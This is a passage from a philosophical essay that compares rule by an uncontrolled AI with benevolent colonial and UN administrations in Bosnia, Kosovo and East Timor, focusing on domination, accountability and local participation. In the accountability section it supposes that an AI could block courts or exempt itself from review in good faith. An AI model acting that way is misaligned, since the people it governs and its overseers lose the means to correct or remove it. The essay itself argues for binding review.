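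Luck has a good reply to the first doubt. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them any less capable of agency.

But the same example shows why the case is hard. A loving father is able to kill his baby in the sense that he is strong enough, but unable in the sense that he could never want to. Republicans need the first sense, because a master might be so fond of his slave that he could never bring himself to sell him. If a ruler's fixed character were enough to make people free, that slave would be free, which republicans deny.

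A kind human master might turn cruel, but the imagined AI cannot. People who object to the master's power only because of that risk should therefore have no objection to the AI, while those who think that living by another's permission is bad in itself should still object. I doubt that the example of the slave can settle which view is right, because we can't easily imagine a human master who is certain to stay kind, and Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits.

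An AI does not dominate people if a limit outside its will leaves it unable to interfere with them. For example, an AI that runs the water supply and has no connection to the courts or the police cannot imprison a journalist, whatever its goals. It lacks the capacity to interfere, which is Pettit's first condition for domination, so it does not dominate the press.

But no such inability can cover the matters an AI governs, because governing involves interfering with people. An AI that cannot set income tax above 40 per cent, for example, still chooses a rate up to that limit. Within that range, taxpayers are free in Pettit's sense only if they control how the AI chooses, as the gambler controls her bank's block.

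Designers could remove all of the AI's discretion by fixing every law in advance, for example by setting income tax at 31 per cent for ever. They would dominate the population as long as they could change the code, but once they were dead nobody could interfere at will. The people might then be free of domination and yet have no say over their laws. Sparrow points out that a machine with a fixed idea of people's interests could also come to disagree with them about what those interests were. Even if the laws stayed good, many people would feel that this arrangement was wrong, and domination may not explain why.

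### Foreign rule that does its subjects good

Philosophers who write about colonialism have looked for a similar explanation. Most colonial rule was so brutal that nobody needs a theory to condemn it, but it is harder to explain what would be wrong with a colonial government that protected people's rights and made them better off.

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because of the terms on which it joins people politically. A political association should offer its members equal and reciprocal terms, both in how they first agree the rules and in the rules themselves. Even a benign coloniser violates the first requirement by imposing the association. Ypi compares this to a woman whose parents force her to marry a drunk who rules the household harshly. They later admit their mistake and force her to marry someone richer and more refined. The second husband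 is better, but again she had no say. Ypi leaves open whether ending the first marriage might be worth the wrong of forcing her into the second.

Following Kant, Ypi holds that newcomers may propose a political association, and residents might even be wrong to refuse a fair offer, but the newcomers may not force it on them or take advantage of their ignorance. In the English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, Maori chiefs ceded sovereignty to Queen Victoria, while in the Maori text they gave up only "government" and kept the full exercise of their chieftainship. An AI that understood far more than the people it dealt with could take advantage of them just as easily, and would have to take great care not to.

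Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, objects that Ypi's principle rules out too much. A police officer who stops a man from beating someone up does nothing wrong, although the attacker never agreed to the officer's authority. Most Swedes never consented to the Swedish government either. Ypi could reply that the wrong is done to the colonised people as a group. But then it would be wrong to take over a tyranny against the tyrant's will even if all his subjects wanted the takeover. Valentini also thinks a group's will matters only because of what the group does for its members.

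Valentini considers a peaceful Swedish takeover of Canada in which Canadians keep their civil liberties and get equal votes in the new union. On one view Valentini sketches, what matters is whether individuals have equal status under the law, and a foreign government can give them that as well as a domestic one. If the takeover still seems wrong, this may be a reflex we learned from real invasions, which are usually violent. On another view Valentini sketches, taking over a reasonably just country could wrong its citizens by disrespecting or alienating them.

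On both views, however, people whose own institutions are seriously unjust have no such complaint against an outsider who governs them justly. Trustees have mostly governed places with seriously unjust institutions, or places they said had them, so Valentini's theory offers the least protection to the people most likely to need it.

Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, thinks that equal votes are not enough either. In Stilz's example, France overthrows Qaddafi in 2011, annexes Libya, governs it justly and gives Libyans the same rights as everyone else in France. The French majority might even win a referendum held across both countries. Most people would still think that Libyans had a claim to their own state. Ireland, which elected members to the British parliament from 1801 until independence in 1922, is a similar real case.

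Stilz explains this by distinguishing two interests that people have in their institutions. As "takers" they want protection and services. As "makers" they want to be able to see the institutions as something they created together. On this account, a state's rule is legitimate if it protects basic rights and if most of its people willingly affirm their part in it, without fear or manipulation. Stilz compares the second interest to a university department's interest in making its own appointments. If the dean overruled her colleagues' choice, Stilz would feel disrespected even if the dean appointed the candidate she had wanted. People governed by a benevolent AI could object for the same reason, even if it chose the policies they wanted.

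Not everybody wants to be a maker. Einstein reportedly compared his relationship with his state to one with a life insurance company. Stilz concedes that if most people felt this way, the objections to a reformed empire would be much weaker. Chan (2024), in *Critical Inquiry of Anna Stilz's Account of Decolonization*, has a different worry, that appeals to affirmation may treat immoral acts as valuable in themselves. The requirement to protect basic rights partly answers this, but it does not explain why people's pride in a shared project should count in its favour if its aims are bad.

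The three theories lead to different judgments about the same cases. People in Martinique and Guadeloupe are full French citizens who elect members of the French parliament. On Ypi's view, France is therefore not currently doing them an injustice, but Stilz would also want to know whether they affirm being part of France. If a decent neighbour annexes a badly governed country and improves it, Ypi considers the annexation wrong because of how it happened, while Valentini sees no wrong in it if the new government treats people justly and as equals. Stilz accepts that foreign rule can be provisionally legitimate while a population develops the capacity for just institutions, but says an impartial international body, never the coloniser, should decide when the population is ready.

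Ypi finds the wrong mainly in the procedure, Valentini in excluding individuals from equal status, and Stilz in people's alienation from their institutions. I find Stilz's account the most convincing about Libya and Ireland, but it is also the easiest for a ruler to satisfy, since it does not require full democracy. A popular AI that protected free speech might do so.

Agrawal and Buchanan hold that the fundamental wrong of colonialism was the colonisers' failure to regard the people they ruled as autonomous. On this view, an AI that regarded the people it governed as autonomous could avoid that wrong. Weltman rejects the view, partly because some colonialism was obviously wrongful even without that failure.

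### One administrator, first human and then artificial

Suppose the UN appoints a retired judge named Marta to govern an island of 300,000 people for life, with no procedure for removing her. She is kind and very good at the job. She consults an elected council before every major decision. In ten years she has overruled it four times, and most islanders now think she was right each time.

On Pettit's account, Marta dominates the islanders because the council's decisions stand only as long as she lets them. A fisherman who needs a harbour licence has good reason to defer to her, even if he has no reason to fear her. For Ypi, it matters that nobody on the island negotiated the terms of her rule. Valentini could object that the islanders lack equal status with her under the law. On Stilz's theory, however, Marta's rule may be legitimate for now if the islanders can speak freely and most of them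 willingly take part in the institutions she runs. It would lose that legitimacy if they became alienated from it, and because she is appointed for life, they would then have no way to end it.

If an AI that nobody controls replaced Marta and made exactly the same decisions, the definition of domination would apply to it just as it does to her, as long as the AI is an agent. Pettit already accepts that groups as well as individuals can dominate people, so his theory doesn't seem to require the dominator to be human.

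One complaint disappears when the ruler is an AI. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose view Pettit discusses, thinks the more basic evil is subordination, which means having another individual as one's superior. In his view only natural persons can stand in this relation, and ranking someone below a collective body would be "a kind of category mistake". Ranking someone below a machine would presumably be the same mistake. An islander might find it easier to obey the AI than Marta, because no other person would stand above him. He would lose this advantage if a company could secretly adjust the AI's decisions.

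The islanders would also be equal to one another, since none of them would have any power over the laws. But this kind of equality isn't worth much by itself. Valentini quotes Ronald Dworkin's remark that private citizens in totalitarian dictatorships also have equal political power, because they have none.

In other ways the islanders have less protection against the AI than against Marta. She depends on local police officers and clerks, and if they all stayed at home, her rule would end despite her letter of appointment. She might also care if her neighbours stopped greeting her, and Pettit counts that kind of pressure as a protection. An AI that ran its own machines would need neither the islanders' work nor their good opinion, so its power over them would be more complete than Marta's, even if it treated them no differently.

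Stilz thinks citizens can see a state as their own creation because they keep it going by paying taxes, obeying the law and working with its officials. People who teach in Marta's schools and sit on her juries can take some credit for both. If the AI did all the administration, the islanders would contribute much less to how they were governed, however much they liked it.

Ypi's account is harder to apply because it defines colonialism as a relation between political groups, and an AI that nobody controls does not act on behalf of another people. Its rule might therefore not be colonial, but it would belong to the larger family of wrongs in which Ypi places colonialism, together with apartheid and the oppression of minorities. In each of these, an association denies its members equality and reciprocity in making decisions. Marta could correct this wrong by resigning and living on the island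 as an ordinary citizen, but it is unclear what equal terms with an AI would be.

Marta is also 68. Islanders who object to being governed like this can expect her rule to end within a few decades, and somebody will then have to decide whether to appoint a successor. The AI could go on governing their grandchildren without anyone having to make such a decision.

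## Making the ruler answer for its decisions

Marta and the AI that replaces her could both make mistakes. If Marta refuses the fisherman his harbour licence because a clerk gave her the wrong file, he can ask her to look again, but he can't appeal to anyone else. People who put up with a ruler they did not choose may still want it to answer for particular decisions.

The campaign group Human Rights Watch describes accountability as the extent to which an institution and its officials "are held responsible for their actions". This definition covers four separate things. Suppose a town council knocks down Emil's garage after mistaking it for the derelict one next door.

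- Giving reasons: the council tells Emil why it did this.
- Independent review: a court that the council does not control decides whether it was entitled to, and can overrule it.
- Sanction: somebody disciplines or dismisses the official responsible, or the voters get rid of the council.
- Remedy: the council rebuilds the garage or pays for a new one.

A government can offer one of these without the others. The council might send Emil a frank letter without replacing his garage, or send him a cheque and then demolish his neighbour's shed.

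It also matters who can demand an answer. An official who has to explain the demolition to the mayor has upward accountability, because he answers to whoever appointed him. If Emil can take the official to court or vote against the mayor, the official also has downward accountability. Foreign administrators have generally answered upward, to governments that would never be subject to their decisions.

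### Petitions to the League of Nations

The League of Nations gave people in the mandates one way to complain. From 1923 they could petition the Permanent Mandates Commission, the panel of experts that examined the mandatory powers' annual reports. They had to send the petition through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments. The Commission would not consider petitions that challenged the mandate itself. It did not inspect the territories. When it suggested in 1926 that it might sometimes hear petitioners in person, the mandatory powers objected and the League Council sided with them.

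In 1928 the Commission considered a petition from nearly 8,000 Samoans against New Zealand's rule. Olaf Nelson, a Samoan merchant whom New Zealand had exiled, travelled to Geneva to speak for them. The Commission refused to hear him and supported New Zealand.

The system made governments give written reasons to outsiders, who sometimes asked difficult questions. But the Commission could only advise the Council, so it could not overturn a decision, punish anyone or award compensation. The UN's Trusteeship Council later went further by hearing petitioners in person and sending missions to visit the territories, though it too could only make recommendations.

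### How the Bonn powers work

Bosnia's High Representative has much more power over individuals than the Mandates Commission ever had over governments. The article *Bosnia Reclaiming Local Power from International Authority* contrasts the mild verbs the Dayton agreement uses for his role, such as "monitor", with the powers of a "utilitarian despot". At the Bonn conference, foreign governments welcomed the High Representative's intention to make binding decisions "as he judges necessary", and the UN Security Council endorsed this in 1998.

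The fullest legal assessment of these powers is the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Constitutional Situation in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2005). The Commission is a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. In practice a dismissal goes roughly as follows:

1. The High Representative decides that an official has broken commitments under the peace agreement. Missing meetings without good cause can also be enough.
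2. He usually consults the ambassadors on the Peace Implementation Council's Steering Board, but the decision is his.
3. He signs an order that names the official and gives reasons. He does not have to hold a hearing.
4. The order takes effect immediately. The official loses the job and may not hold public office again until a High Representative lifts the ban.
5. The official cannot appeal to a court, but may ask the High Representative to lift the ban.

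He imposes laws in much the same way, and they apply as soon as he says so.

Since 1997 the High Representatives have issued more than 900 decisions and dismissed close to 200 officials. Paddy Ashdown, a former leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats who held the post from 2002 to 2006, issued the most decisions. On 30 June 2004 he dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials. Republika Srpska had not arrested anyone wanted by the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, and Ashdown believed that its ruling party was helping the party's founder, Radovan Karadžić, to hide. He removed the party's president, Dragan Kalinić, who was also speaker of Republika Srpska's elected assembly. According to the order, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the party controlled its money too loosely to rule out that some was reaching Karadžić.

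This was a serious reason, but it was not an accusation that Kalinić had paid anyone. A court might have asked what he knew and whether he could have stopped it. The following year Republika Srpska began handing over suspects, but it is hard to say how much the dismissals contributed because the European Union was also pressing it to do so.

Later High Representatives used the powers less, until Christian Schmidt, a former German minister, took over in August 2021. Soon after the polls closed on election night in October 2022, he changed the constitution of the Federation, the half of Bosnia that Bosniaks and Croats share. His changes enlarged its upper house and altered how parties form a government. In April 2023 he suspended parts of that constitution for a day so that a government could take office. That July he made it a crime, punishable by prison, to ignore a High Representative's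 decisions. He imposed new election technology in 2024, and in 2025 he stopped public funding for two parties in Republika Srpska's government.

Schmidt could point out that the Federation had failed to form a new government after the 2018 election, leaving a caretaker cabinet in office for over four years. But voters in October 2022 had cast their ballots without knowing what rules the winners would follow to form a government. Since July 2023, Bosnians have also faced prison for defying Schmidt, though they cannot prosecute him, sue him or vote him out.

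### The case for a ruler without judges

Defenders of the Bonn powers say there was no alternative because elected politicians obstructed legislation. In Bosnia's parliament, representatives of each of the three main peoples could block laws and often did. The Venice Commission found that these politicians had tended to be unable or unwilling to agree on most matters. It considered the High Representative's laws decisive in letting people travel freely around the country and refugees return. Most politicians it met in the Federation agreed that the powers had been indispensable, but those in Republika Srpska were mostly hostile to them. Republika Srpska's president gave the Commission a file of more than 60 decisions removing politicians from office.

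The Commission also thought it would have been unrealistic to send dismissals to Bosnian courts straight after the war, because many of the people dismissed were powerful and the courts were too weak to deal with them. This is a good reason to keep the cases away from local judges, but not from foreign ones, who would not have had to fear a Bosnian party boss. The Commission therefore proposed a panel of independent lawyers, possibly all foreign because the files were confidential, who would have to agree to each dismissal.

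A panel like this would have slowed the High Representative down, but it would not have given obstructive politicians a veto. The defence is therefore a better argument for giving an outsider strong powers than for leaving his decisions without review.

The Commission described the commitment of successive High Representatives to Bosnians' well-being as "beyond doubt", and thought their laws had generally been good for the country. It also thought they had dismissed people on serious grounds. Even so, it refused to accept that they should go on dismissing people "without any possibility of appeal and any input by an independent body". Its objection would also apply to a well-aligned AI, because someone who has lost a job and the right to stand for election has a claim to be heard whether or not the ruler meant well.

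Hearings help prevent mistakes, partly by supplying evidence. The argument that an AI would need them less, because it would have better evidence and so make fewer mistakes, is therefore only partly right. The dismissed official may be the only person who knows he was in hospital on the day of the meeting he missed. An AI could ask him before deciding, as Ashdown could have done, but if it misjudged his answer he would need someone else to appeal to.

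The Commission acknowledged that some supervision already existed. The High Representative answers politically to the Peace Implementation Council and reports to the UN Security Council. Both are forms of upward accountability, and even these were in dispute by Schmidt's time. Russia did not recognise him because the Security Council had never endorsed his appointment.

Ashdown told the Bosnian parliament that he "substantially" agreed with the Commission's report (*Speech by the High Representative and European Union Special Representative, Paddy Ashdown*). He had already begun to let some of the people he had dismissed return to public life, but neither he nor his successors set up the panel.

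### A court ruling and the order that answered it

Kalinić and Milorad Bilbija, a senior intelligence official whom Ashdown dismissed in December 2004, took their case to Bosnia's Constitutional Court. The Court had already begun reviewing some of the High Representative's acts. It reasoned that when he imposes a law, he is standing in for the Bosnian parliament, so the Court can strike the law down if its content breaks the constitution. The judges called this functional duality, because the same official acts in two roles. The Court reviewed a law on passports this way in 2001, according to its case summary, *In general*, but it would not consider whether the High Representative had needed to impose the law.

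Dismissals were harder to challenge, because the High Representative made them under his international mandate. In July 2006, in case AP-953/05, the Court confirmed that it could not review them. It could still consider whether two men he had dismissed had an effective way to challenge the decision, according to the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's *As to the exceptional admissibility*. It found that they had none, which violated Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that Bosnia would have to raise the matter with the international bodies that appointed the High Representative.

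The next High Representative, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, responded in March 2007 with the Office of the High Representative's *Order on the Implementation of the Decision of the Constitutional Court* (2007). Despite the title, it blocked most of what the ruling might have achieved:

- Bosnia's presidency was to send the Court's concerns to the chair of the Peace Implementation Council's Steering Board. The chair was the High Representative.
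- He would treat any attempt to create a domestic body to review decisions under his international mandate as undermining the peace agreement, which was itself a ground for dismissal.
- Courts had to reject any case challenging one of his decisions unless he gave his consent first.
- No court anywhere could review the order.

Schwarz-Schilling had concerns beyond protecting his office. The UN had refused to certify some police officers as fit to serve, and he thought a decision Bosnia's government made in December 2006 was incompatible with those refusals. He feared that the ruling could be misread in ways that put Bosnia in breach of its obligations to the UN. He also complained that the judges had not invited him to put his side of the case. People dismissed without a hearing had been making the same complaint for years.

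According to the order, High Representatives had already lifted fifty bans at the request of the people concerned. This helped those fifty people, but the High Representative chose whom to help and when. Everyone else still depended on him to judge his own decisions.

### Immunity in Kosovo

The UN mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) had a similar problem in a purer form because it was the whole government. Judges decided court cases, but under UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999), the mission's head, the Special Representative, could appoint and remove them.

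UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/47* (2000) then made the mission immune from "any legal process". The mission's most senior officials were immune from local courts for anything they did in Kosovo, even if it was unrelated to their jobs. The UN Secretary-General could waive an official's immunity if he thought the immunity impeded justice and waiving it would not harm the mission. Residents could bring claims for injury or damaged property to commissions the mission would set up, unless the harm came from "operational necessity".

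The UN usually needs immunity to stop a host government from harassing its staff. But in Kosovo the UN was the government, as the mission's own Ombudsperson, Marek Antoni Nowicki, pointed out. Nowicki, a Polish human rights lawyer, concluded that such broad immunity violated people's right to go to court. He also criticised the Special Representative for detaining people outside the court system. In 2001 the mission created a commission to review these detentions, which handled one case before closing.

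Nowicki could investigate and recommend but not order anything. When he found a violation, he had to report it to the Special Representative, who was often responsible for it. In *Reviewing Governmental Acts of the United Nations in Kosovo*, Everly says the reports had an important "sunshine effect" because they publicised abuses. The mission sometimes acted on them, and sometimes disagreed or did not reply. In February 2006 it turned the Ombudsperson's office into a local institution and took away its power to investigate the UN. Human Rights Watch and other groups objected.

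A few judges tried to review the mission's laws anyway. In 2004 a court of three foreign and two local judges heard a claim by Serb workers who had missed out on money from the sale of their company. An UNMIK regulation required claimants to prove discrimination with documents, which few victims would have. The judges refused to apply this requirement, accepted other evidence and ruled for the workers. Later that year the mission approved a law with a fairer rule, but one of its lawyers told Everly that this had nothing to do with the ruling. In another case, Kosovo's telecoms regulator had signed a mobile phone contract against the wishes of the Special Representative, who had cancelled the tender. In 2005 a court ordered that the contract go ahead, but the mission called the judgment unenforceable and the contract never took effect.

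UNMIK's lawyers insisted that no court in Kosovo could review the Special Representative's acts on any grounds. Officials worried that weak, biased or intimidated judges might obstruct the peace. Everly takes this worry seriously and thinks one attempt at review was badly reasoned. But foreign judges led several of the attempts, and the mission resisted those too. Everly recommends a special court for such cases, with foreign judges or a mix of foreign and local ones, much like the panel the Venice Commission wanted for Bosnia.

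The European Court of Human Rights did not hold these administrations to account. In March 2000 some boys in northern Kosovo found unexploded cluster bomblets. One went off, killing Gadaf Behrami and badly injuring his brother Bekim. Their father sued France, arguing that its soldiers, who were responsible for the area, should have marked or cleared the site. In 2007 the Court attributed the failure to the UN, which was in charge of mine clearance. It held that it could not review conduct attributable to the UN because the UN has never joined the European Convention, as the case note *Behrami v. France* (2008) explains. The Court soon applied the same reasoning to Bosnia and rejected complaints from dismissed officials, including Kalinić and Bilbija.

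### The lead camps

In March 2006 the UN mission created the Human Rights Advisory Panel to hear complaints against the mission. The panel was made up of international jurists and could find that the mission had violated someone's rights. But its *Annual report 2010* states that the panel is "not a court and cannot order compensation". The head of the mission alone decided whether to act on the panel's findings.

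Its best-known case began in 1999, when attackers destroyed the Roma quarter of Mitrovica and about 8,000 people had to leave. The UN put around 600 of them in camps on land contaminated with lead from a nearby mining and smelting complex. It planned to house them there for 45 to 90 days, but the last camp did not close until 2013. The most detailed account is *Toxic Injustice* (2022), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Opre Roma Kosovo, a Roma movement. According to its summary of American government tests, nearly all children who grew up in the camps had dangerous levels of lead in their blood at some point. Several children and adults died, but nobody knows how many deaths the lead caused.

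Little of this happened because the UN didn't know about the pollution. A UN expert said in 2019 that reports on it were available in 1999, and that the UN began protecting its peacekeepers in 2000 but did nothing for the residents until 2006 (Euronews 2019). The residents then spent ten years looking for someone who could rule on their complaint.

In February 2006, 122 of them claimed compensation from the UN's Office of Legal Affairs in New York. They had received no answer by 2008, when a group of 143 residents complained to the Advisory Panel. The mission argued that the Panel should wait for the Office to decide. When the Panel went ahead in 2009, the mission rewrote the Panel's rules to exclude any case that the Office might one day consider, which forced the Panel to drop the complaint. The mission also set a deadline of 31 March 2010 for new complaints.

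In July 2011 the Office of Legal Affairs rejected the claims in a two-page letter. It said that its procedure covered only private claims, and that these amounted to a review of how the mission had carried out its mandate as Kosovo's interim administration. By this reasoning, a resident could seek compensation for a crash caused by a UN driver, but not for harm the UN caused as her government, such as the poisoning of her child.

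The Panel reopened the case in 2012 and decided it in February 2016. It found that the mission had violated the residents' rights to life and health, among others, and that racial prejudice had affected how it treated them. It recommended a public apology and compensation. Two months later the mission's head expressed "regret" about the residents' health, and UNMIK (2016) reminded readers in its press release that the Panel was "not a tribunal but an advisory body".

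In 2017 the UN Secretary-General set up a voluntary trust fund for projects to help Roma communities more broadly. A UN spokesperson told Prishtina Insight, a Kosovo news site, that the fund aimed to raise about $5 million. By late 2022 it had received one donation of $10,000, enough to give each of the 138 people in the final case about $72. The UN had run some small projects, including campaigns on dental hygiene and breast cancer, but had paid no compensation.

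Other complainants fared no better. The Panel closed 527 cases and found violations in 83 of the last 88, according to IntelliNews' *Human rights panel slams violations by UN mission in Kosovo*. Many concerned the mission's failure to properly investigate killings and disappearances. In its final report, the Panel said that UN officials had turned the process into "a human rights minstrel show" and that complainants had become victims twice, according to Prishtina Insight. In UNMIK's *SRSG’s statement to the press*, the mission's head welcomed the report and thanked the Panel.

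A well-aligned AI would probably have prevented the poisoning. It would have known about the lead and cared about the children at least as much as about the soldiers, and it would not have rewritten the rules to save itself embarrassment. It is less clear that it would have paid the families. A spokesperson for the UN's peacekeeping department defended the fund as a way to help Roma communities "more broadly and comprehensively". An AI with a limited budget might in good faith prefer community projects to individual payments, because a clinic could well do more good than 138 cheques. Human Rights Watch's *UN Compensate Kosovo Lead Poisoning Victims* (2017) argues that a general service does not remedy the harm to a particular person, who has a right to compensation. If so, a ruler that thinks only about doing the most good can overlook what it owes someone it has wronged.

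### Few mistakes, or mistakes that someone corrects

Review and remedy shorten how long a ruler's mistakes last. Over time, this can matter more than having a ruler whose better motives and knowledge lead to fewer mistakes, as an invented example shows.

Ruler A makes 10 wrong decisions a year, such as refusing a pension to someone who qualifies, and nobody can correct them. Ruler B makes 30 a year, but at the end of each year a court corrects half of all uncorrected errors, including those from earlier years. At the end of the first year, 15 of B's errors remain. The second year's 30 bring the total to 45, and the court halves that to 22.5.

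| End of year | A's standing errors | B's standing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 26.25 |
| 4 | 40 | about 28 |
| 10 | 100 | about 30 |

A is three times as accurate, but by the end of the third year more people are living with its mistakes. Its total keeps growing by 10 a year, while B's levels off near 30, where the court corrects as many errors each year as B makes. In general, if a ruler makes *m* errors a year and a court corrects a share *r* of all uncorrected errors at the end of each year, the total settles at *m*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If A were more accurate, its total would take longer to pass B's but would still do so. At one error a year, it would draw level after about thirty years.

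The example leaves out several things that could favour A. Some errors expire, as when a wrongly refused permit would have lasted only a year. Courts also overturn good decisions. If B's court introduced 5 new errors a year, B would level off at 35 instead of 30. And some errors cannot be corrected, such as those that made a child spend years in the camps. In such cases, avoiding the mistake matters far more than reviewing it afterwards, and a country might reasonably prefer A. The example is strongest for pensions, licences, dismissals and bans, where a correction still helps the person years later.

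### What an AI could answer for

An AI need not be like ruler A, because people could in principle make it answer to a court like B's. The most accurate ruler with a good court would do better than either A or B. But each part of accountability works differently when the ruler is an AI.

An AI could easily send everybody a detailed explanation of its decisions within seconds, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. People do this too, but an AI is easier to test because reviewers can repeat the same decision many times, which they couldn't do with a minister. Suppose an AI refuses Jana a restaurant licence and gives her fire exits as the reason. Reviewers can submit the same application with better exits, and then with a different surname, and see which change alters the result. The test works only if the reviewers have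 access to the system that made the decision and the AI cannot recognise their applications as tests.

Independent review is harder where the AI knows much more than the judges. But courts already rule on the work of surgeons and engineers, with the help of other surgeons and engineers. The Advisory Panel did not need to know how to govern Kosovo to see that children with lead in their blood should live somewhere else. Judges would struggle more with a policy whose benefits the AI expects only in forty years. Another AI could advise them, but a copy of the ruler would probably repeat its mistakes, so they would need one built by different people in a different way.

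The reviewers would also need powers that the AI could not take away. Kosovo's mission changed the Panel's rules in the middle of a case, and Bosnia's High Representative exempted himself from review by using his authority to interpret the peace agreement. An AI with final authority to interpret its own mandate could do the same with good intentions, for example by blocking a court that it was sure was about to make a harmful mistake. The court's decisions would therefore have to bind the AI even when it disagreed with them.

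Sanctions give officials a reason to behave and remove those who have shown that they should not have power. A well-aligned AI does not need the incentive, and it is hard to see what fining or imprisoning a program would mean. Removal still matters, though. If an AI keeps misjudging disability claims, somebody should be able to stop it from deciding them, go back to an earlier version or return the work to people. The people who built, installed or supervised it can also face ordinary penalties, which gives them a reason to look for faults, but those penalties do little once nobody can change the AI.

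People harmed by an AI's decisions can be compensated whether or not a machine can be guilty. An AI has no savings, so the state or the company that runs it has to pay. The voluntary fund for the Roma families shows why the government should set that money aside before anyone gets hurt, and why the ruler should not decide the claims. A law could also entitle people to payment whenever the AI's error harmed them, without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless.

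An AI that answers only to its developer would be accountable upward, like the High Representative. The developer might correct faults that damaged its reputation or sales, but a pensioner in a small town might still have nobody to complain to.

Self-correction would be much better than nothing. If ruler A found and corrected half of its standing errors each year, its total would level off at 10, well below B's. A well-aligned AI would try to correct its errors, and it could recheck millions of old decisions whenever it got new information. Human administrators have also corrected themselves sometimes, as when the High Representatives lifted those fifty bans.

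But self-correction works only on errors the ruler can recognise. Suppose that 8 of A's 10 yearly errors are slips, such as a misread date, and that each year it corrects half of the slips still standing. The other 2 come from a mistaken assumption that also guides its checks, for instance that nobody in good health minds leaving the village where they grew up. The slips level off at about 8, but the other errors grow by 2 a year. After eleven years A has about 30 standing errors, as many as B, and it would defend 22 of those decisions if asked.

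## Local participation and the loss of local capacity

Villagers could have told ruler A that it was wrong about leaving home, but a court hears from people only after the ruler has decided. Local ownership would bring them in earlier. The term means real control by the governed population over the decisions and institutions of an administration, and a population can have more or less of it. Suppose a foreign administrator wants to close one of a district's two hospitals. The residents' part in this could take any of five forms, from the weakest to the strongest:

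1. Being informed: the administrator tells them which hospital will close and why.
2. Being consulted: she asks for their views first, but may ignore them.
3. Sharing the decision: residents sit on the board that decides, though the outsiders on it can outvote them.
4. Holding a veto: neither hospital closes unless a residents' council agrees. The council can't order her to open a third.
5. Deciding: the council chooses, and she can only advise it.

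Chesterman (2003) complains in *You, the People* that administrators have often spoken of ownership while offering much less than control. He objects mainly to the pretence. If real local control were possible, he argues, nobody would need an international administration, so ownership must be the administration's goal and cannot be its method. Officials who claim otherwise only make local people suspicious. His demand for honesty is fair, but his argument treats control as all or nothing, when a population that cannot run an army may still be able to run its clinics.

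### East Timor under the UN

The East Timorese went from being consulted to governing themselves in under three years. After they voted to leave Indonesia in 1999, Indonesian soldiers and allied militias wrecked about 70 per cent of the territory's infrastructure. The independence movement's umbrella organisation, the CNRT, led by the former guerrilla Xanana Gusmão, asked for a limited role in the transitional government, but Ford and Oppenheim report that the UN administrator, Sergio Vieira de Mello, ignored the proposal.

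The UN's political department had planned something similar, which would have given the Timorese political authority alongside the UN's own administration, according to *International Intervention and Elite Incentives*, but the peacekeeping department's plan left this out. *The “Empty-Shell” Approach* (Lemay-Hebert, 2011) quotes a member of the planning team, who recalled that the team was told to take the Kosovo plan and "reconfigure it to fit East Timor". But in Kosovo rival governments were competing for power, whereas most Timorese supported a single movement.

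The Security Council told Vieira de Mello to consult the Timorese closely but gave him all the power. He set up a National Consultative Council with a Timorese majority, but he could disregard its advice. Outside the capital, the CNRT was already doing much of the work of a government. In Ermera district it handed out food because aid agencies had failed to organise the distribution. A leaked UN report on the district called the CNRT's role extremely important but recommended that the UN take over so that people would see the UN as the authority.

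The World Bank wanted elected village councils to help decide how to spend reconstruction grants. The mission objected that it could not recognise local authorities before formal elections. In March 2000 Jarat Chopra, who ran the mission's office for the districts, resigned publicly, and a month later all 13 district administrators signed a protest against centralisation.

*The UN and East Timor* (Chopra, 2001) describes how the mission blocked plans to give authority to the districts. *Building State Failure in East Timor* (Chopra, 2002) argues that the UN's authoritarian rule left no room for peaceful opposition, and so discouraged the open disagreement that democracy needs. Chopra had lost a fight inside the mission, so he was not neutral, but the 13 administrators had the same complaint. *Legitimacy and UN-Administration of Territory* (Knoll) cites another critic, Joel Beauvais, who identified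 the Security Council and donor countries as the mission's main constituencies. A mission that must satisfy donors has a reason to prefer quick results to slow training.

In July 2000 the mission began a policy known as Timorisation. Vieira de Mello gave Timorese four of the eight main cabinet posts and kept police, justice, finance and political affairs for international staff. An all-Timorese National Council replaced the earlier council, but its members were not elected and he could veto its decisions. By December the Timorese ministers were threatening to resign. They described themselves as "caricatures of ministers in a government of a banana republic", with no power, duties or resources.

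Peter Galbraith, who negotiated an oil treaty for the mission, later said that Vieira de Mello never overturned a decision of this transitional government. If so, the ministers were limited less by his veto than by their lack of staff, money and duties. A fully Timorese cabinet took over after elections in August 2001, and the country became independent in May 2002.

### Whether anyone was left to govern

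UN officials defended their approach by describing East Timor as an "empty shell". Indonesia had never let a Timorese professional class develop, and the Indonesian administrators had fled. The mission's acting legal adviser, Hansjörg Strohmeyer, wrote that there was not "a single lawyer" in the territory. International troops dropped leaflets asking anyone with legal training to come forward.

East Timor still had more local capacity than this suggests. A World Bank assessment, which used Timorese staff, estimated that 20 to 25 per cent of civil servants had left, so most may still have been there. Village chiefs and councils were still settling disputes, but the mission took more than a year to acknowledge them officially. In a 2003 survey, 84 per cent of respondents found this traditional justice easier to understand than the courts. The mission had some reason for caution, because traditional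 justice often treated women unfairly. But its health division shared authority between Timorese and international staff from the start, and delivered services very successfully.

Skills were scarce. In January 2005 all 22 Timorese judges failed their evaluations after more than four years on probation. This makes it hard to believe that the Timorese could have run every institution in 1999, but it also suggests that years of UN rule and assistance had done little to prepare them. *Peacekeepers as nation-builders* (2001) notes that the mission's design made no provision for building local capacity.

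Vieira de Mello admitted he had arrived with "a bunch of generalists" who had never governed anything. An AI would not have that weakness, but its expertise would make it even easier to leave local people out.

Timorese leaders also made choices that left the state weak. In mid-2000 the mission offered them either a faster handover of civil service posts or a faster transfer of political power, and they chose political power.

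### The crisis of 2006

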